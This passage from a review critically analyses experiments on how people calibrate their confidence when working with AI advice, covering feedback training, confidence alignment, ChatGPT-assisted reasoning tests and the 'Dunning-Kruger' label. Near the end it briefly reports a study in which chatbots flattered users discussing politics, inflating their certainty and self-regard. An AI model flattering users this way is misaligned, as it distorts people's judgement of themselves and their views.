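ECE can fall without people becoming better at judging themselves. If someone is 80% confident on average and their accuracy rises from 70% to 76%, their confidence is closer to their accuracy even though it hasn't changed. The methods that lowered ECE also raised accuracy, so the rise in accuracy could explain at least part of the fall in ECE. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because betting raised accuracy without significantly lowering ECE, though the difference between the methods could be due to chance.

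The shares of overconfident and underconfident answers did not differ significantly between the groups. This is weak evidence that the methods failed to change people's confidence, because even well-calibrated people give many such answers.

Participants also rated how well their self-confidence had reflected their chances of being right. The control group gave higher ratings than the groups that argued the opposite or received feedback, even though its calibration was the worst. Unlike the control group, those two groups had reason to doubt themselves, because they had just listed reasons they might be wrong or seen their own mistakes. Asking users whether they need help with calibration would therefore be a poor way to find those who do.

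Each method suits different work. Arguing the opposite takes too long for quick decisions, though it may be worthwhile when mistakes are serious. Betting would be hard to introduce in many serious jobs, and feedback requires past cases with known outcomes. The researchers chose feedback for their experiment with an AI because the income data provided plenty of such cases and feedback had not made the task less pleasant.

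### Testing feedback with an AI

In the third experiment, 57 people had the feedback session and then judged 20 profiles with the AI's help. Another 60 saw only a few demonstration cases before judging the 20 profiles. Everyone first answered alone and stated their confidence, then saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and gave a final answer.

| Measure | Feedback group compared with the other group |
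|---|---|
| ECE of first answers | Lower |
| Accuracy before advice | Higher, at 78% |
| Accuracy after advice | Higher |
| Agreement fraction | No significant difference |
| Switch fraction | No significant difference (27% in the feedback group) |
| Followed whoever was more confident | More often |
| Under-reliance | Lower |
| Over-reliance | No significant difference |
| Accuracy on cases where the first answer differed from the AI's | No significant difference |

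*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites the study as showing that better-calibrated self-confidence leads people to rely on AI more rationally and improves the results. People who had the feedback session did make more correct decisions with the AI, but the experiment doesn't show that this was because they used its advice better.

The feedback group was already more accurate than the group without feedback before seeing any advice. It scored 78%, slightly better than the AI's 75%, and the advice did not significantly improve that score. The group without feedback did no better than the AI before or after the advice. To show that feedback helped people use the AI, Ma and colleagues would need to show that the feedback group gained more from the advice, not only that it finished with a higher score.

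The advice could do little to help the feedback group. In the 2023 study, people working alone were right in just over half of the cases the AI got wrong. If that was also true here, the feedback group disagreed with the AI on about five of the 20 profiles. Switching to the AI's answer on 27% of those would have changed only one or two answers per person.

People in the feedback group more often chose the more confident answer, whether it was their own or the AI's, which is the best evidence that they used the advice differently. Ma and colleagues call this a more rational use of the confidence figures. When both the person and the AI are well calibrated, choosing this way applies the comparison rule to stated confidence.

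But the measure depends on how confident people are as well as how they use that confidence. The feedback group kept 73% of its answers when it disagreed with the AI. Someone who kept 73% of their answers regardless of confidence would follow the more confident party in about 45% of disagreements if they were more confident than the AI in 40% of them, and in about 55% if they were more confident in 60%. The result could therefore mean only that practice made people more confident. If feedback made them less confident, as it should for overconfident people, the result is better evidence for Ma and colleagues' interpretation.

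### Practice could explain much of the gain

The feedback group judged 20 more profiles than the other group and saw the correct answer to each one. Income follows a few broad patterns, such as higher pay for people with more education, and someone could learn a fair amount about them from 20 examples. People could therefore have learned more from seeing the answers here than they did with Fügener and colleagues' photographs.

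Ma and colleagues suggest that the feedback group did better alone because the session encouraged careful thinking. They also recommend calibration as training because it improves people's own performance. But if the session worked as training, the gain in accuracy is not evidence that correcting self-confidence helps people use an AI.

Practice could also have reduced under-reliance without changing how anyone used the advice. The two people in the earlier example never took the AI's advice, but the more skilled one had an under-reliance rate of 13% and the other 33%. Ma and colleagues recognise that this measure depends on people's own skill, so they also looked at accuracy on cases where the first answer differed from the AI's. Feedback made no significant difference on that stricter measure. But each person had only about five such cases, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

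Some evidence suggests that practice isn't the whole explanation. People who argued the opposite in the second experiment became more accurate without seeing any extra answers, so careful thinking alone can help. Cau and Spano later gave people similar feedback on the same kind of task, and the feedback alone did not improve accuracy or ECE on later cases without AI.

A better experiment would add a group that sees the correct answers to the 20 extra profiles but gets no feedback on confidence. People in another group could see only their overall result, such as "you were 80% confident on average and got 65% right", without the answer to any particular profile. They could correct their confidence but would learn almost nothing about who earns more than $50,000. If they used the AI just as effectively as the group with full feedback, the improvement would be due to calibration.

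### Why under-reliance fell and over-reliance did not

Ma and colleagues give three possible reasons why over-reliance did not fall. The feedback may not have improved people's calibration enough. Following the more confident party can also lead to mistakes, because even a well-calibrated AI is sometimes confident and wrong, or unsure and right. And self-confidence is only one influence on reliance. Others include expertise and trust in the AI.

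The feedback did seem to backfire in this way in some cases. The feedback group made fewer errors than the other group when the AI's confidence was a good guide to whether it was right, but more when its confidence was misleading.

But this can't explain much of the over-reliance in the income experiment. The table shows the AI's advice on the 20 profiles, assuming the same mix as in the first experiment.

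| AI's advice | Number of profiles | Effect of following the more confident party |
|---|---|---|
| Right, with high confidence | 9 | Tends to help |
| Wrong, with low confidence | 4 | Tends to help |
| Right, with low confidence | 6 | Tends to hurt |
| Wrong, with high confidence | 1 | Tends to hurt |

The AI gave wrong advice with high confidence on only one profile. On its other four mistakes, following the more confident party should have protected people from the bad advice. Where the AI's confidence was misleading, the AI was usually right but unsure, and people who rejected its advice would add to under-reliance. If this were the feedback's main effect, it would have worsened under-reliance more than over-reliance. The fall in under-reliance probably came mostly from the nine profiles where the AI was right and confident.

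The balance would be worse with an AI that made more of its mistakes confidently, so Ma and colleagues recommend checking an AI's calibration before trying to calibrate its users.

Practice offers a simpler explanation for the difference between the two errors. A logistic regression learns which details usually go with high pay, so it tends to be wrong about people who don't fit the pattern, such as a married graduate in a management job who earns less than $50,000. A person who studies 20 examples will mostly learn the same pattern. They will do better on the profiles the AI gets right, which lowers under-reliance, but no better on the exceptions it gets wrong. But practice doesn't easily explain the extra errors where the AI's confidence was misleading, so feedback may also have changed how people used that confidence.

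Over-reliance may also have fallen by too little for the experiment to detect. Ma and colleagues recruited enough people to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations between the groups. They would have had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a difference half that size.

Over-reliance was also harder to measure than under-reliance, because the AI was wrong on only five profiles and right on 15. Suppose a person would, on average, answer incorrectly on half of the profiles the AI got wrong and a fifth of those it got right. Chance alone would typically move their over-reliance rate by about 22 percentage points, but their under-reliance rate by only about ten. An experiment meant to show whether calibration protects people from bad advice should therefore include far more than five cases of bad advice.

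## When the AI's stated confidence changes the user's own

Ma and colleagues wanted people to compare their own confidence with the AI's and follow whichever was higher. This only works well if the two are independent, but people who see an AI's confidence on case after case may adjust their own towards it. Psychologists had already found a similar effect, which they call confidence alignment, in pairs of people. The partners' confidence grows more alike when they work together and can stay alike afterwards.

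Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, looked for the same effect with an AI. They gave 270 US residents the income task from Ma and colleagues' study. Participants judged 40 profiles alone, then 40 with an AI, then 40 more alone. They stated their confidence in each answer on a slider from 51% to 100%. The AI was a random forest, a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees. In the middle round, it was right 80% of the time and its confidence averaged 80.4%. People's own answers were right 64% of the time.

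In the middle round, everyone gave an answer and a confidence level before seeing the AI's. In some groups, the AI was an advisor and people made the final decision themselves. In others, the AI was a peer, and the computer chose whichever answer had the higher confidence. In the rest, the AI's answer was always final and people only watched. Half the participants also learned after every question, in all three rounds, whether they had been right.

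### How far people's confidence moved

For each round, Li and colleagues measured how far a person's average confidence was from the AI's 80.4%, in either direction. The table shows how much this difference shrank, in standard deviations.

| | With the AI, compared with the first round | Alone again, compared with the first round |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Feedback after every question | 0.32 | 0.18 (p = 0.09) |
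| Everyone | 0.42 | 0.30 |

People's confidence moved closer to the AI's while they worked with it, and most of the shift remained in the last round. Feedback weakened the effect, and the remaining shift in the feedback group could be due to chance. How people cooperated with the AI made no significant difference, so an AI's confidence may affect people's own even when they don't use its advice.

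The shift was probably small in absolute terms. Among people who had the AI as an advisor, the difference between their confidence and the AI's had a standard deviation of 5.2 percentage points in the middle round. If the spread was similar elsewhere, a shift of 0.42 standard deviations is about two points.

Everyone worked with the AI in the middle round, so it is harder to tell what changed their confidence. Most people started less confident than the AI, so if practice alone had made them more confident, they would have moved towards the AI's level of 80% anyway. Li and colleagues reply that some people who started above that level came down, but a general rise in confidence combined with regression to the mean could produce both movements. Better evidence for alignment is that people moved slightly away from the AI's level once the AI was gone, because a steady effect of practice would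 have kept them moving towards it.

*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* did include a comparison group, and found no lasting effect. People planned four events, and some of them got advice from a generative AI on the second and third. Self-confidence fell slightly between the first event and the last, but it fell just as much among people who got no advice. Two rounds of advice are far fewer than 40, though, so this is only weak evidence against a slow drift.

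### Who gains and who loses from the shift

Alignment changes people's confidence but not their accuracy, so its effect on calibration depends on how confident they were to begin with. Suppose the AI's confidence averages 80% and everyone's own confidence moves a quarter of the way towards it.

| User | Accuracy | Confidence before and after | Error in confidence before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
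| Overconfident, and more confident than the AI | 64% | 92% → 89% | 28 → 25 points too high |
| Overconfident, but less confident than the AI | 64% | 72% → 74% | 8 → 10 points too high |
| Well calibrated | 64% | 64% → 68% | 0 → 4 points too high |
| Underconfident | 76% | 68% → 71% | 8 → 5 points too low |

The shift moves the very overconfident user's confidence closer to their actual accuracy but moves the well-calibrated user's further from it. The underconfident user's calibration improves at first, but moving all the way to 80% would make them overconfident by four points.

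In the middle round, 201 of the 270 participants were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving towards it made their calibration worse. Another 25 were overconfident and more confident than the AI, and 44 were underconfident. Li and colleagues report that, at equal accuracy, those among the 201 whose confidence was closer to the AI's had higher ECE (a correlation of −0.80 between ECE and distance from the AI). This correlation would appear even if the AI had no influence on anyone, because if two such people are equally accurate, the more confident one is both closer to the AI's 80% and further from their actual accuracy.

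They also found that more accurate people were slightly more confident in the first round (a correlation of 0.17) but not in the later rounds (0.06 and 0.03), and concluded that calibration had got worse. But with 270 people, the first correlation could be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.29, which overlaps with the plausible ranges for the other two. People also differed little in skill, which made a strong correlation with confidence less likely. Their accuracy over all 120 profiles had a standard deviation of 5.3 points, and luck alone could account for up to about 4.4.

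The shift in confidence can help the very overconfident user much more than it harms the well-calibrated one. Suppose the AI disagrees with the very overconfident user and states 90% confidence. At 92% confidence, the user would have kept their own answer, but at 89% they follow the AI, which is far more likely to be right. If the AI disagrees with the well-calibrated user at 66% confidence, that user would have followed it before the shift but now keeps their own answer. They lose little, because their chance of being right was 64%, almost the same as the AI's. A small shift changes a well-calibrated person's decision only when their answer and the AI's are about equally likely to be right.

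### Using the shift on purpose

Li and colleagues suggest pairing overconfident users with an AI that states lower confidence. This would be one way to do what Takayanagi and colleagues call shaping, but they calculated its benefits by assuming perfect control over people's confidence. A drift of about two points after 40 cases shows much less control than they assumed.

Lowering the AI's stated confidence would also change how people treat its advice. *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente et al., 2026) found that people accepted recommendations more readily when the AI expressed high confidence, even when it was wrong, and that low confidence led them to reject accurate ones. An overconfident user already tends to reject too much good advice. An AI that sounded less sure might make the user slightly humbler but give them another reason to ignore it. If the AI were more accurate than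 it claimed, it would also be giving users false information.

### Miscalibrated people and the AI's advice

Among the 90 people who had the AI as an advisor, those with a higher ECE more often missed good advice (a correlation of 0.34) and less often gave in to bad advice (−0.23). Overconfidence should have this effect because it makes people reject both kinds of advice. Ma and colleagues had found a positive correlation between ECE and over-reliance, but they counted every wrong final answer after wrong advice, whereas Li and colleagues counted only cases where the person was right at first.

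Skill could still explain some of this. If the researchers measured both errors as shares of all tasks, as their definitions suggest, less skilled people would have more chances to miss good advice and fewer right answers to give up, because they start with more wrong answers.

When the AI was a peer, a higher ECE was associated with lower accuracy for the pair (−0.43). The computer always chose the more confident answer, so an overconfident person could overrule a better AI without considering its advice.

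People's confidence in their final decisions moved much further toward the AI's than their confidence in their own answers did. With the AI as advisor, people's confidence differed from the AI's average confidence by 7.9 points for first answers but only 3.0 for final answers. People can reasonably become more confident when another source agrees, but that confidence is in a joint answer. An experimenter who treats it as self-confidence will confuse what people know about themselves with what the AI has told them.

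### Who counts as well calibrated

This confusion matters for two studies by Cau and Spano, who wanted to fit an AI's help to each user's calibration and so needed a rule for deciding who was overconfident. In Study 1, 128 people judged 20 income profiles without an AI. After each profile, they received feedback on their answer and their confidence, the same kind that Ma and colleagues had used.

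Cau and Spano subtracted each person's accuracy from their average confidence. They classed people as well calibrated if the difference was within five percentage points of zero, overconfident if it was above that range, and underconfident if it was below. By this rule, 116 people (90.6%) were overconfident, 11 (8.6%) were well calibrated and one (0.8%) was underconfident.

The researchers chose a threshold of five points by trying every whole number from 0 to 20 and calculating the percentage of people each would class as well calibrated. Taking the first quartile of those percentages gave five, and so did finding the sharpest bend in the curve. A third method, finding the threshold at which the people inside it had the lowest average ECE, gave three or four. None of these methods tests whether people inside the threshold make better decisions with an AI than people just outside it.

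Five points is also a very narrow range for a test of 20 questions, where a single answer changes accuracy by five points. Someone whose confidence and true accuracy are both exactly 60% will fall inside it only if they get 11, 12 or 13 right, which happens about half the time. The rest of the time, the rule would classify them as overconfident or underconfident.

Chance would produce errors in both directions, so it can't explain why 116 people were overconfident and only one was underconfident. But the task left little room for underconfidence, because the lowest sensible confidence was 50% and participants were right only 61% of the time. Someone with 61% accuracy would have to average less than 56% confidence to count as underconfident. Cau and Spano expect more underconfidence on harder tasks, but people overestimated themselves on the hard quizzes in Moore and Healy's study.

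### Feedback, then no AI, ordinary AI or fitted AI

In Study 2, 159 new people went through the same 20 profiles with feedback. At the end they saw a summary of their calibration and learned whether they were overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. They then judged another 20 profiles without feedback, in three groups of 53. One group had no AI, another used the two-stage procedure and saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and the third had help fitted to their calibration. The researchers had chosen the profiles so that the AI's confidence matched its accuracy, and it was right on 15 of the 20.

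| | Accuracy during feedback | Accuracy afterwards | Overconfident during feedback | Overconfident afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62.3% | 60.4% | 42 of 53 | 44 of 53 |
| Two-stage AI | 62.9% | 70.3% | 49 of 53 | 25 of 53 |
| Fitted AI | 60.7% | 67.1% | 49 of 53 | 34 of 53 |

People who worked without an AI did not improve in accuracy or ECE after the feedback. This doesn't quite contradict Ma and colleagues, who found that feedback lowered ECE compared with a group that received none. Everyone in Study 2 received feedback, so the study can't show how people would have done without it. The starting measurement also came from the feedback round, when people may already have begun to adjust. But 44 of the 53 people without an AI were still overconfident afterwards, so the feedback can't have corrected much.

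With the two-stage AI, accuracy was 9.9 points higher than without AI, and ECE was 0.079 lower (95% confidence interval 0.034 to 0.124). Fitted help raised accuracy by 6.7 points, but its effect on ECE could be due to chance.

Cau and Spano attribute the lower ECE in the two-stage group to people copying the AI's answers and confidence. Their best evidence is that ECE fell from 0.163 to 0.088 when the same people judged the same profiles again after seeing the AI's advice. People can hardly have learned that much about their own ability between one answer and the next. Those who agreed with the AI more often also had a lower ECE.

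Among the overconfident people in this group, 88% of final answers matched the AI's, which Cau and Spano call excessive. But much of this agreement was there from the start. These people switched to the AI's answer in 59% of their initial disagreements, which implies that they had initially agreed with it on roughly 70% of profiles and switched on about 17%.

People were poor at choosing when to agree with the AI. Because each question had only two answers, the published error rates show that they ended up agreeing with it 89% of the time when it was right and 86% when it was wrong. Agreeing every time would still have given them 75% accuracy, better than the 70% they achieved. Relying heavily on the AI was therefore a sensible way to get more answers right, but it makes their ECE useless as a measure of how well they judged their own accuracy.

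Two personality traits were also linked to users' confidence or accuracy. People who enjoy effortful thinking (a high "need for cognition") thought they had got 72% of answers right, compared with 66% for the others, but were no more accurate. People who scored high on actively open-minded thinking, a willingness to weigh evidence against their own view, were more accurate (68% compared with 63%). Much of this advantage probably came from agreeing with the AI more often, since it was better at the task than they were.

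### Why the fitted help was hardly fitted

The system chose each person's form of help by comparing their accuracy and average confidence with the AI's. When the AI's confidence was high, overconfident people who were more confident than the AI but less accurate saw its answer immediately, to try to anchor their judgement. When its confidence was low, they had to answer first. For well-calibrated people, the computer usually chose between their answer and the AI's by taking the one given with more confidence, and those who did better than the AI worked alone.

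Of the 53 people in this group, 46 received the same treatment because they were overconfident, less accurate than the AI and more confident than it. The other seven were split among three different arrangements. The experiment therefore mostly compared one fixed mixture of interfaces with the ordinary two-stage procedure, and provides very little evidence on whether fitting help to the user works. Testing that would require users who differ more from one another and a comparison group who received the same forms of help at random.

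These 46 people also show how much the effect of alignment depends on the AI's confidence. The AI's confidence averaged 75%, and most people in the fitted group were more confident than that, so moving towards it would have improved their calibration. In Li and colleagues' experiment, with nearly the same task, most people were overconfident but still below the AI's 80%, so moving towards it made their calibration worse.

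### How copying produces a good ECE

Suppose someone working alone judges 60% of profiles correctly, with an average confidence of 80%. They then copy every answer and confidence level from an AI that is right 75% of the time.

| | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 60% | 80% | 0.20 |
| Copying a calibrated AI | 75% | 75% | 0 |
| Copying an AI that is always 95% confident | 75% | 95% | 0.20 |
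| Working alone again, with nothing learned | 60% | 80% | 0.20 |

The person knows equally little about their own ability in every row. (The 0.20 for working alone assumes they are overconfident at every level of confidence.) Their ECE falls to zero with the calibrated AI because they copy the AI, so their ECE is the same as the AI's. If they had copied the overconfident AI, an experimenter would have found no improvement.

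Handing parts of the thinking to an AI can also make people's calibration worse, as Cheatle and Banks (2026) report in *Accurate but Not Confident or Confident but Not Accurate?*

One remedy is to calculate ECE only from the answers people give before seeing the advice on each case, as Ma and colleagues did. Cau and Spano's figures allow a rough version of this comparison, although they report two sets of ECE values that don't match. In the set that fits their before-and-after comparison, ECE was 0.19 without AI and 0.09 for final answers with the two-stage AI. ECE for first answers with that AI was 0.163, so about three-quarters of the apparent improvement appeared only after people had seen the AI's answer.

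The remaining quarter may be due to chance or to users' confidence aligning with the AI's. The AI's confidence on the current case can't affect users' first answers, but if Li and colleagues are right, its confidence on earlier cases still can.

### Telling copying from self-knowledge

Testing people again without the AI would rule out direct copying. Cau and Spano included a group that never used the AI, but they did not test anyone alone after using it. Li and colleagues tested everyone alone afterwards but had no such group. An experiment with both would show whether people who had worked with an AI ended up better calibrated than people who had practised without one for as long.

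Even this wouldn't be enough if alignment persists. After using the calibrated AI, the person in the table might have an average confidence of 76% instead of 80%. Their ECE alone would then fall from 0.20 to 0.16, though they had only absorbed the AI's typical level of confidence. Likewise, if people in the earlier experiment on cancerous blood cells had been overconfident, the AI's understated probabilities could have lowered their confidence without teaching them anything about their own skill.

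An experimenter could test whether people had learned their own accuracy or had drifted towards the AI's confidence by giving two groups different AIs. Both AIs would be calibrated, but one would see fewer details of each profile, so its accuracy and confidence would average 65% while the other's averaged 85%. Everyone would then judge the same new profiles alone. If people had learned how accurate they were, both groups' confidence would settle near their own accuracy. If their confidence had moved a quarter of the way towards their AI's, the groups' average confidence would differ by five points.

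The final round should also measure discrimination, by comparing each person's confidence on the answers they got right with their confidence on those they got wrong. Lowering every rating by four points can improve an overconfident person's ECE, but it doesn't change the difference between the two.

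## Reasoning tests with ChatGPT: judging one's own work when an AI did part of it

People who use a chatbot often paste in the question without answering it themselves first, unlike participants in two-stage experiments. They read the reply and submit an answer that is partly theirs and partly the chatbot's. When they are asked how well they did, they have to judge joint work, whose quality depends on the chatbot's accuracy as well as their own.

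*Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments on how people judge their own work when ChatGPT did part of it. *Computers in Human Behavior* later published the work as *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*.

### Twenty law-school questions

The experimenters used 20 logic questions from the admission test for US law schools, the same 20 that Jansen and colleagues used. In one question, participants read an author's remark that people can fool a lie detector, then choose which of five statements it implies.

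In the first experiment, 246 US residents answered 20 questions, each shown beside a chat window running GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from May 2024. They had to send it at least one message per question and could copy the question with a button. After each answer they rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and at the end they estimated how many questions they had got right using the AI.

The second experiment added a group of 207 people who worked without ChatGPT, alongside 245 who worked with it. The experimenters promised everyone a £0.50 bonus if their estimate came close to their actual score.

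| | Actual score out of 20 | Estimated score | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, with ChatGPT | 13.0 | 16.5 | 3.5 |
| Second experiment, with ChatGPT | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Second experiment, alone | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |
| Jansen and colleagues' participants, alone | 9.5 | 10.9 | 1.4 |

ChatGPT helped people a good deal, though they did slightly worse than ChatGPT alone, which averaged 13.65 over 100 runs.

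In the first experiment, people with ChatGPT overestimated themselves far more than Jansen and colleagues' participants did. But in the second experiment, people who worked alone overestimated themselves about as much as those with ChatGPT. The published statistics imply that ChatGPT changed the average overestimate by between −0.9 and +0.7 questions. The gap in the first experiment therefore probably came from another difference between the two samples, such as where the researchers recruited them.

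The second comparison also has a weakness, because the researchers excluded 43 of the 250 people who worked alone but only five of the 250 who used ChatGPT, mostly for finishing too quickly. People who rush probably score low without realising it, so keeping them would most likely have increased the overestimate among those working alone.

ChatGPT made little difference to discrimination either. In the second experiment, the confidence of people using it averaged 86 on right answers and 83 on wrong ones, compared with 78 and 73 for people working alone. Fernandes and colleagues also calculated the probability that a person would be more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. It was 62% with ChatGPT and 61% without, where 50% is chance.

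### Overrating oneself or overrating ChatGPT

A person can overestimate a joint score by overrating themselves, by overrating the AI, or both. If k is the share of final answers that are the person's own work, and the rest come from the AI, then

overestimate = k × (overestimate of own accuracy) + (1 − k) × (overestimate of the AI's accuracy)

Suppose two people would each score 9.5 out of 20 alone, and ChatGPT would score 13.7.

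| | Overrates themselves | Overrates ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Believes they would score alone | 16 | 9.5 |
| Believes ChatGPT would score | 12 | 18 |
| What they do | Keep all their own answers | Copy all of ChatGPT's |
| Estimated final score | 16 | 18 |
| Actual final score | 9.5 | 13.7 |
| Overestimate | 6.5 | 4.3 |

Both would count as overestimating their performance, but the first ignores good advice and the second accepts everything unchecked. This explains how He and colleagues could find that overestimators took less advice, while the people who overestimated themselves with ChatGPT mostly relied on it heavily. Participants in He and colleagues' study had to commit to an answer first, so those who then kept it were mainly rating their own work.

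The second person in the table judges their own ability exactly right, so they would learn nothing from feedback on their unaided score. Copying ChatGPT was also the better choice. Their mistake would matter for other decisions, such as whether to check the work before handing it in.

Participants in the first experiment resembled the second person more than the first, though they overrated both ChatGPT and themselves. After the test, they estimated that ChatGPT alone would have got 17.7 questions right, about four too many. They thought they would have got 11.6 right without it, about two more than Jansen and colleagues' participants scored. The ChatGPT figure needs some caution, because the answers varied more than a scale from 0 to 20 allows, so some people must have entered numbers above 20. But among people who scored 14 or 16, whose answers show no sign of this problem, the average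 estimates were 17.7 and 18.0.

When asked how they had used the chatbot, 145 of the 246 described relying on it heavily, often by pasting in the question and taking the answer. Another 53 used it to check answers they had worked out themselves, and 31 described it as a partner. Heavy reliance does not seem to explain why some people overestimated their scores more than others. The heavy users overestimated by 3.8 questions on average, and those who saw ChatGPT as a partner by 5.1. The setup encouraged copying, since everyone had to consult ChatGPT on every question, including ones they could have answered without it.

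### What happened to the Dunning-Kruger pattern

When people used ChatGPT, the lowest scorers still overestimated themselves the most, although Fernandes and colleagues report that the Dunning-Kruger effect disappeared. In the first experiment, the bottom group averaged 10.8 and guessed 15.3, an overestimate of 4.5 questions, while the top group scored 16 and guessed 17.7. The difference in overestimation between the groups was statistically significant in both experiments, though in the second it was smaller with ChatGPT than without it.

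What disappeared was one term in a statistical model, which separates a general tendency to overestimate from what the researchers call metacognitive noise:

actual share right = Φ(θ)

estimated share right = Φ((θ + b) ÷ σ)

Here θ is a person's skill, b is the bias everyone in the group shares, and σ is the noise. The function Φ turns any number into a proportion, with 0 becoming 50%. If σ is 1, people's estimates follow their skill, apart from the shared bias. If σ is larger, estimates bunch towards the middle, so weak performers guess too high and strong ones too low. The researchers count a pattern as a Dunning-Kruger effect only if b is above 0 and σ is above 1.

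For Jansen and colleagues' participants, b was 0.23 and σ was 1.78. For people with ChatGPT in the first experiment, b was 0.45 and σ was 1.01. With these values, the equations give the following estimates.

| Actual share right | Estimate without AI | Estimate with ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 43% | 47% |
| 50% | 55% | 67% |
| 70% | 66% | 83% |
| 80% | 73% | 90% |

In the model, good performers underestimate themselves when they work without AI. With ChatGPT, everyone overestimates themselves. Weaker performers still overestimate more, partly because someone who is right 80% of the time has less room to guess too high.

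In the second experiment, σ was 1.53 for people working alone (plausible range 1.18 to 1.96) and 1.13 for people using ChatGPT (0.93 to 1.36). The ranges overlap, so this is weaker evidence of a difference.

There was also little variation in skill left to study. In the first experiment, 136 of the 246 people scored 14, 15 or 16, and nobody scored higher. When most people take their answers from the same chatbot, someone with a low score may simply have received worse replies. Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge that ChatGPT may have made people equally skilled and equally unaware, rather than giving the unskilled more insight into their own performance.

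The same bunching also weakens the observation that 55% of participants did better than ChatGPT. ChatGPT averaged 13.65, so anyone who scored 14 or more counts as having beaten it. A person who copied every answer from ChatGPT could easily do that by luck.

### People who knew more about AI

Fernandes and colleagues found a slight tendency for participants who claimed more technical understanding of AI to overestimate their scores more, with a correlation of 0.21 in the first experiment and 0.20 in the second. These participants did not score any higher. Participants rated their own AI literacy on a 31-item questionnaire covering technical understanding, critical appraisal and practical use.

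A correlation of 0.2 accounts for only about 4% of the variation in overestimates. The other two parts of the questionnaire had weaker correlations, and only one of those four correlations across the two experiments was statistically significant. In the second experiment, people who claimed more technical understanding were also slightly worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, but the first experiment did not clearly show this.

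Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, suggests in Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* that AI literacy may be too technical to help people use AI well. But the questionnaire measured what people said they knew about AI. Someone who rates themselves generously on everything will claim to understand AI and also guess that they scored high, whether or not they know anything about it. So the result gives no reason to think that teaching people about AI would make their self-assessments worse.

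### When people stop saying "I don't know"

If people misjudge joint work because they trust the AI's part, they should do worst when the AI is wrong and they can't tell. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) created that situation in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. In five experiments with 3,132 people, they asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer.

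The researchers chose questions about details that people rarely write about online, so that a language model would probably invent an answer. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time, and the researchers did not write its wrong answers themselves. In the first experiment, people queried the model live, and the other experiments used recordings of its wrong answers. When the researchers tried stronger models, these often got most of the questions right, but all of them failed on the hardest.

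The news report *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (Constantin, 2026) presents three figures from different experiments in this work as if they were a single result.

| | Without AI | With AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions left unanswered | 44% | 3% | Study 1b, 310 people |
| Questions answered correctly | 27.5% | 9.2% | Studies without money at stake, pooled |
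| Average confidence, from 0 to 100 | 29.6 | 75.9 | Study 2, without money at stake |

In Study 2, the only one that measured confidence, the share of unanswered questions fell from 17% to 1%. This drop is smaller than the headline figure, perhaps because being asked about their confidence encouraged people to guess.

In Study 2, people without AI gave an average confidence of about 30 and were right on 28% of questions, so on average they had a good idea of how little they knew. People with AI gave an average confidence of 76 and were right on 10%. Fewer answers were correct with AI, so the advice must have led some people to give up correct answers that they knew or would have guessed.

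Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation, since the AI was nearly always wrong. But participants had no way of knowing that. Someone who has usually seen chatbots get facts right, and who only vaguely remembers the film, has a fair reason to take the chatbot's word. The experiments show how badly people can misjudge joint work when the AI fails on a kind of question they expect it to get right, but can't establish that people answer too readily in general. The researchers say nobody has yet tested whether "I don't know" becomes as rare when the advice is usually right.

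In three of the experiments, some participants earned ten cents for a right answer and lost ten cents for a wrong one. Under this rule, people should answer only if they think they are more likely to be right than wrong. With reminders of the rule on every question (Study 3), people with AI asked for advice on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and their accuracy rose from 11% to 16%. They left 8% of questions unanswered instead of 2%. At those rates, they would lose about 36 cents on average over the six questions, compared with about three cents for people without AI and nothing for anyone who skipped every question.

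The problem also occurs when people don't choose to ask for advice. When the advice appeared automatically and no money was at stake, people left 1% of questions unanswered, compared with 35% without AI.

### Handing over memory, judgement or both

Working with an AI can make people underconfident as well as overconfident. Cheatle and Banks gave people diagnostic decisions to make and varied how much of the work an AI did. The AI could help with memory, by keeping track of the information, with judgement, by helping to reach the conclusion, or with both. Confidence matched accuracy most closely among people who worked unaided. Those who handed over only judgement became overconfident, while those who handed over both memory and judgement became underconfident.

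People may have been underconfident because their decisions improved while they felt they had contributed little. This is a guess, but it would fit the formula for joint work, because people who underrate the AI's part will underestimate the result. Those who handed only the judgement to the AI still had to keep track of the facts, and may have felt more ownership of the conclusion than they should have.

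Cheatle and Banks note that underconfidence is a known cause of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. People who hand most of the work to an AI may therefore hand over even more later, a risk the chess players also faced.

### Whether "Dunning-Kruger" is the right name

Journalists often describe overconfidence with AI as a Dunning-Kruger effect, in which unskilled people overestimate themselves more than skilled people do. Futurism used the term for a study in which more than 3,000 people discussed politics with chatbots. Those whose chatbot flattered them became more certain of their views and rated themselves more intelligent, moral and kind. But Futurism's account doesn't compare skilled and unskilled people, and it would not be a Dunning-Kruger effect if flattery made everyone think better of themselves.

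The phrase "in reverse" in Neuroscience News' headline about the ChatGPT experiments is also inaccurate. If the pattern were reversed, the best performers would have overestimated themselves most, but in those experiments the worst performers did.

In *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, Christopher Koch, an independent researcher, argues for dropping the label "Dunning-Kruger effect". The effect relates how good people are to how good they think they are, but Koch says that an account of AI use needs four factors: the quality of the output, the person's understanding, their opinion of their own ability, and how well their confidence matches their accuracy. A weak student working without an AI writes a weak essay, so the essay is a fair guide to ability, but with an AI the same student can hand in a good essay without understanding the subject any better.

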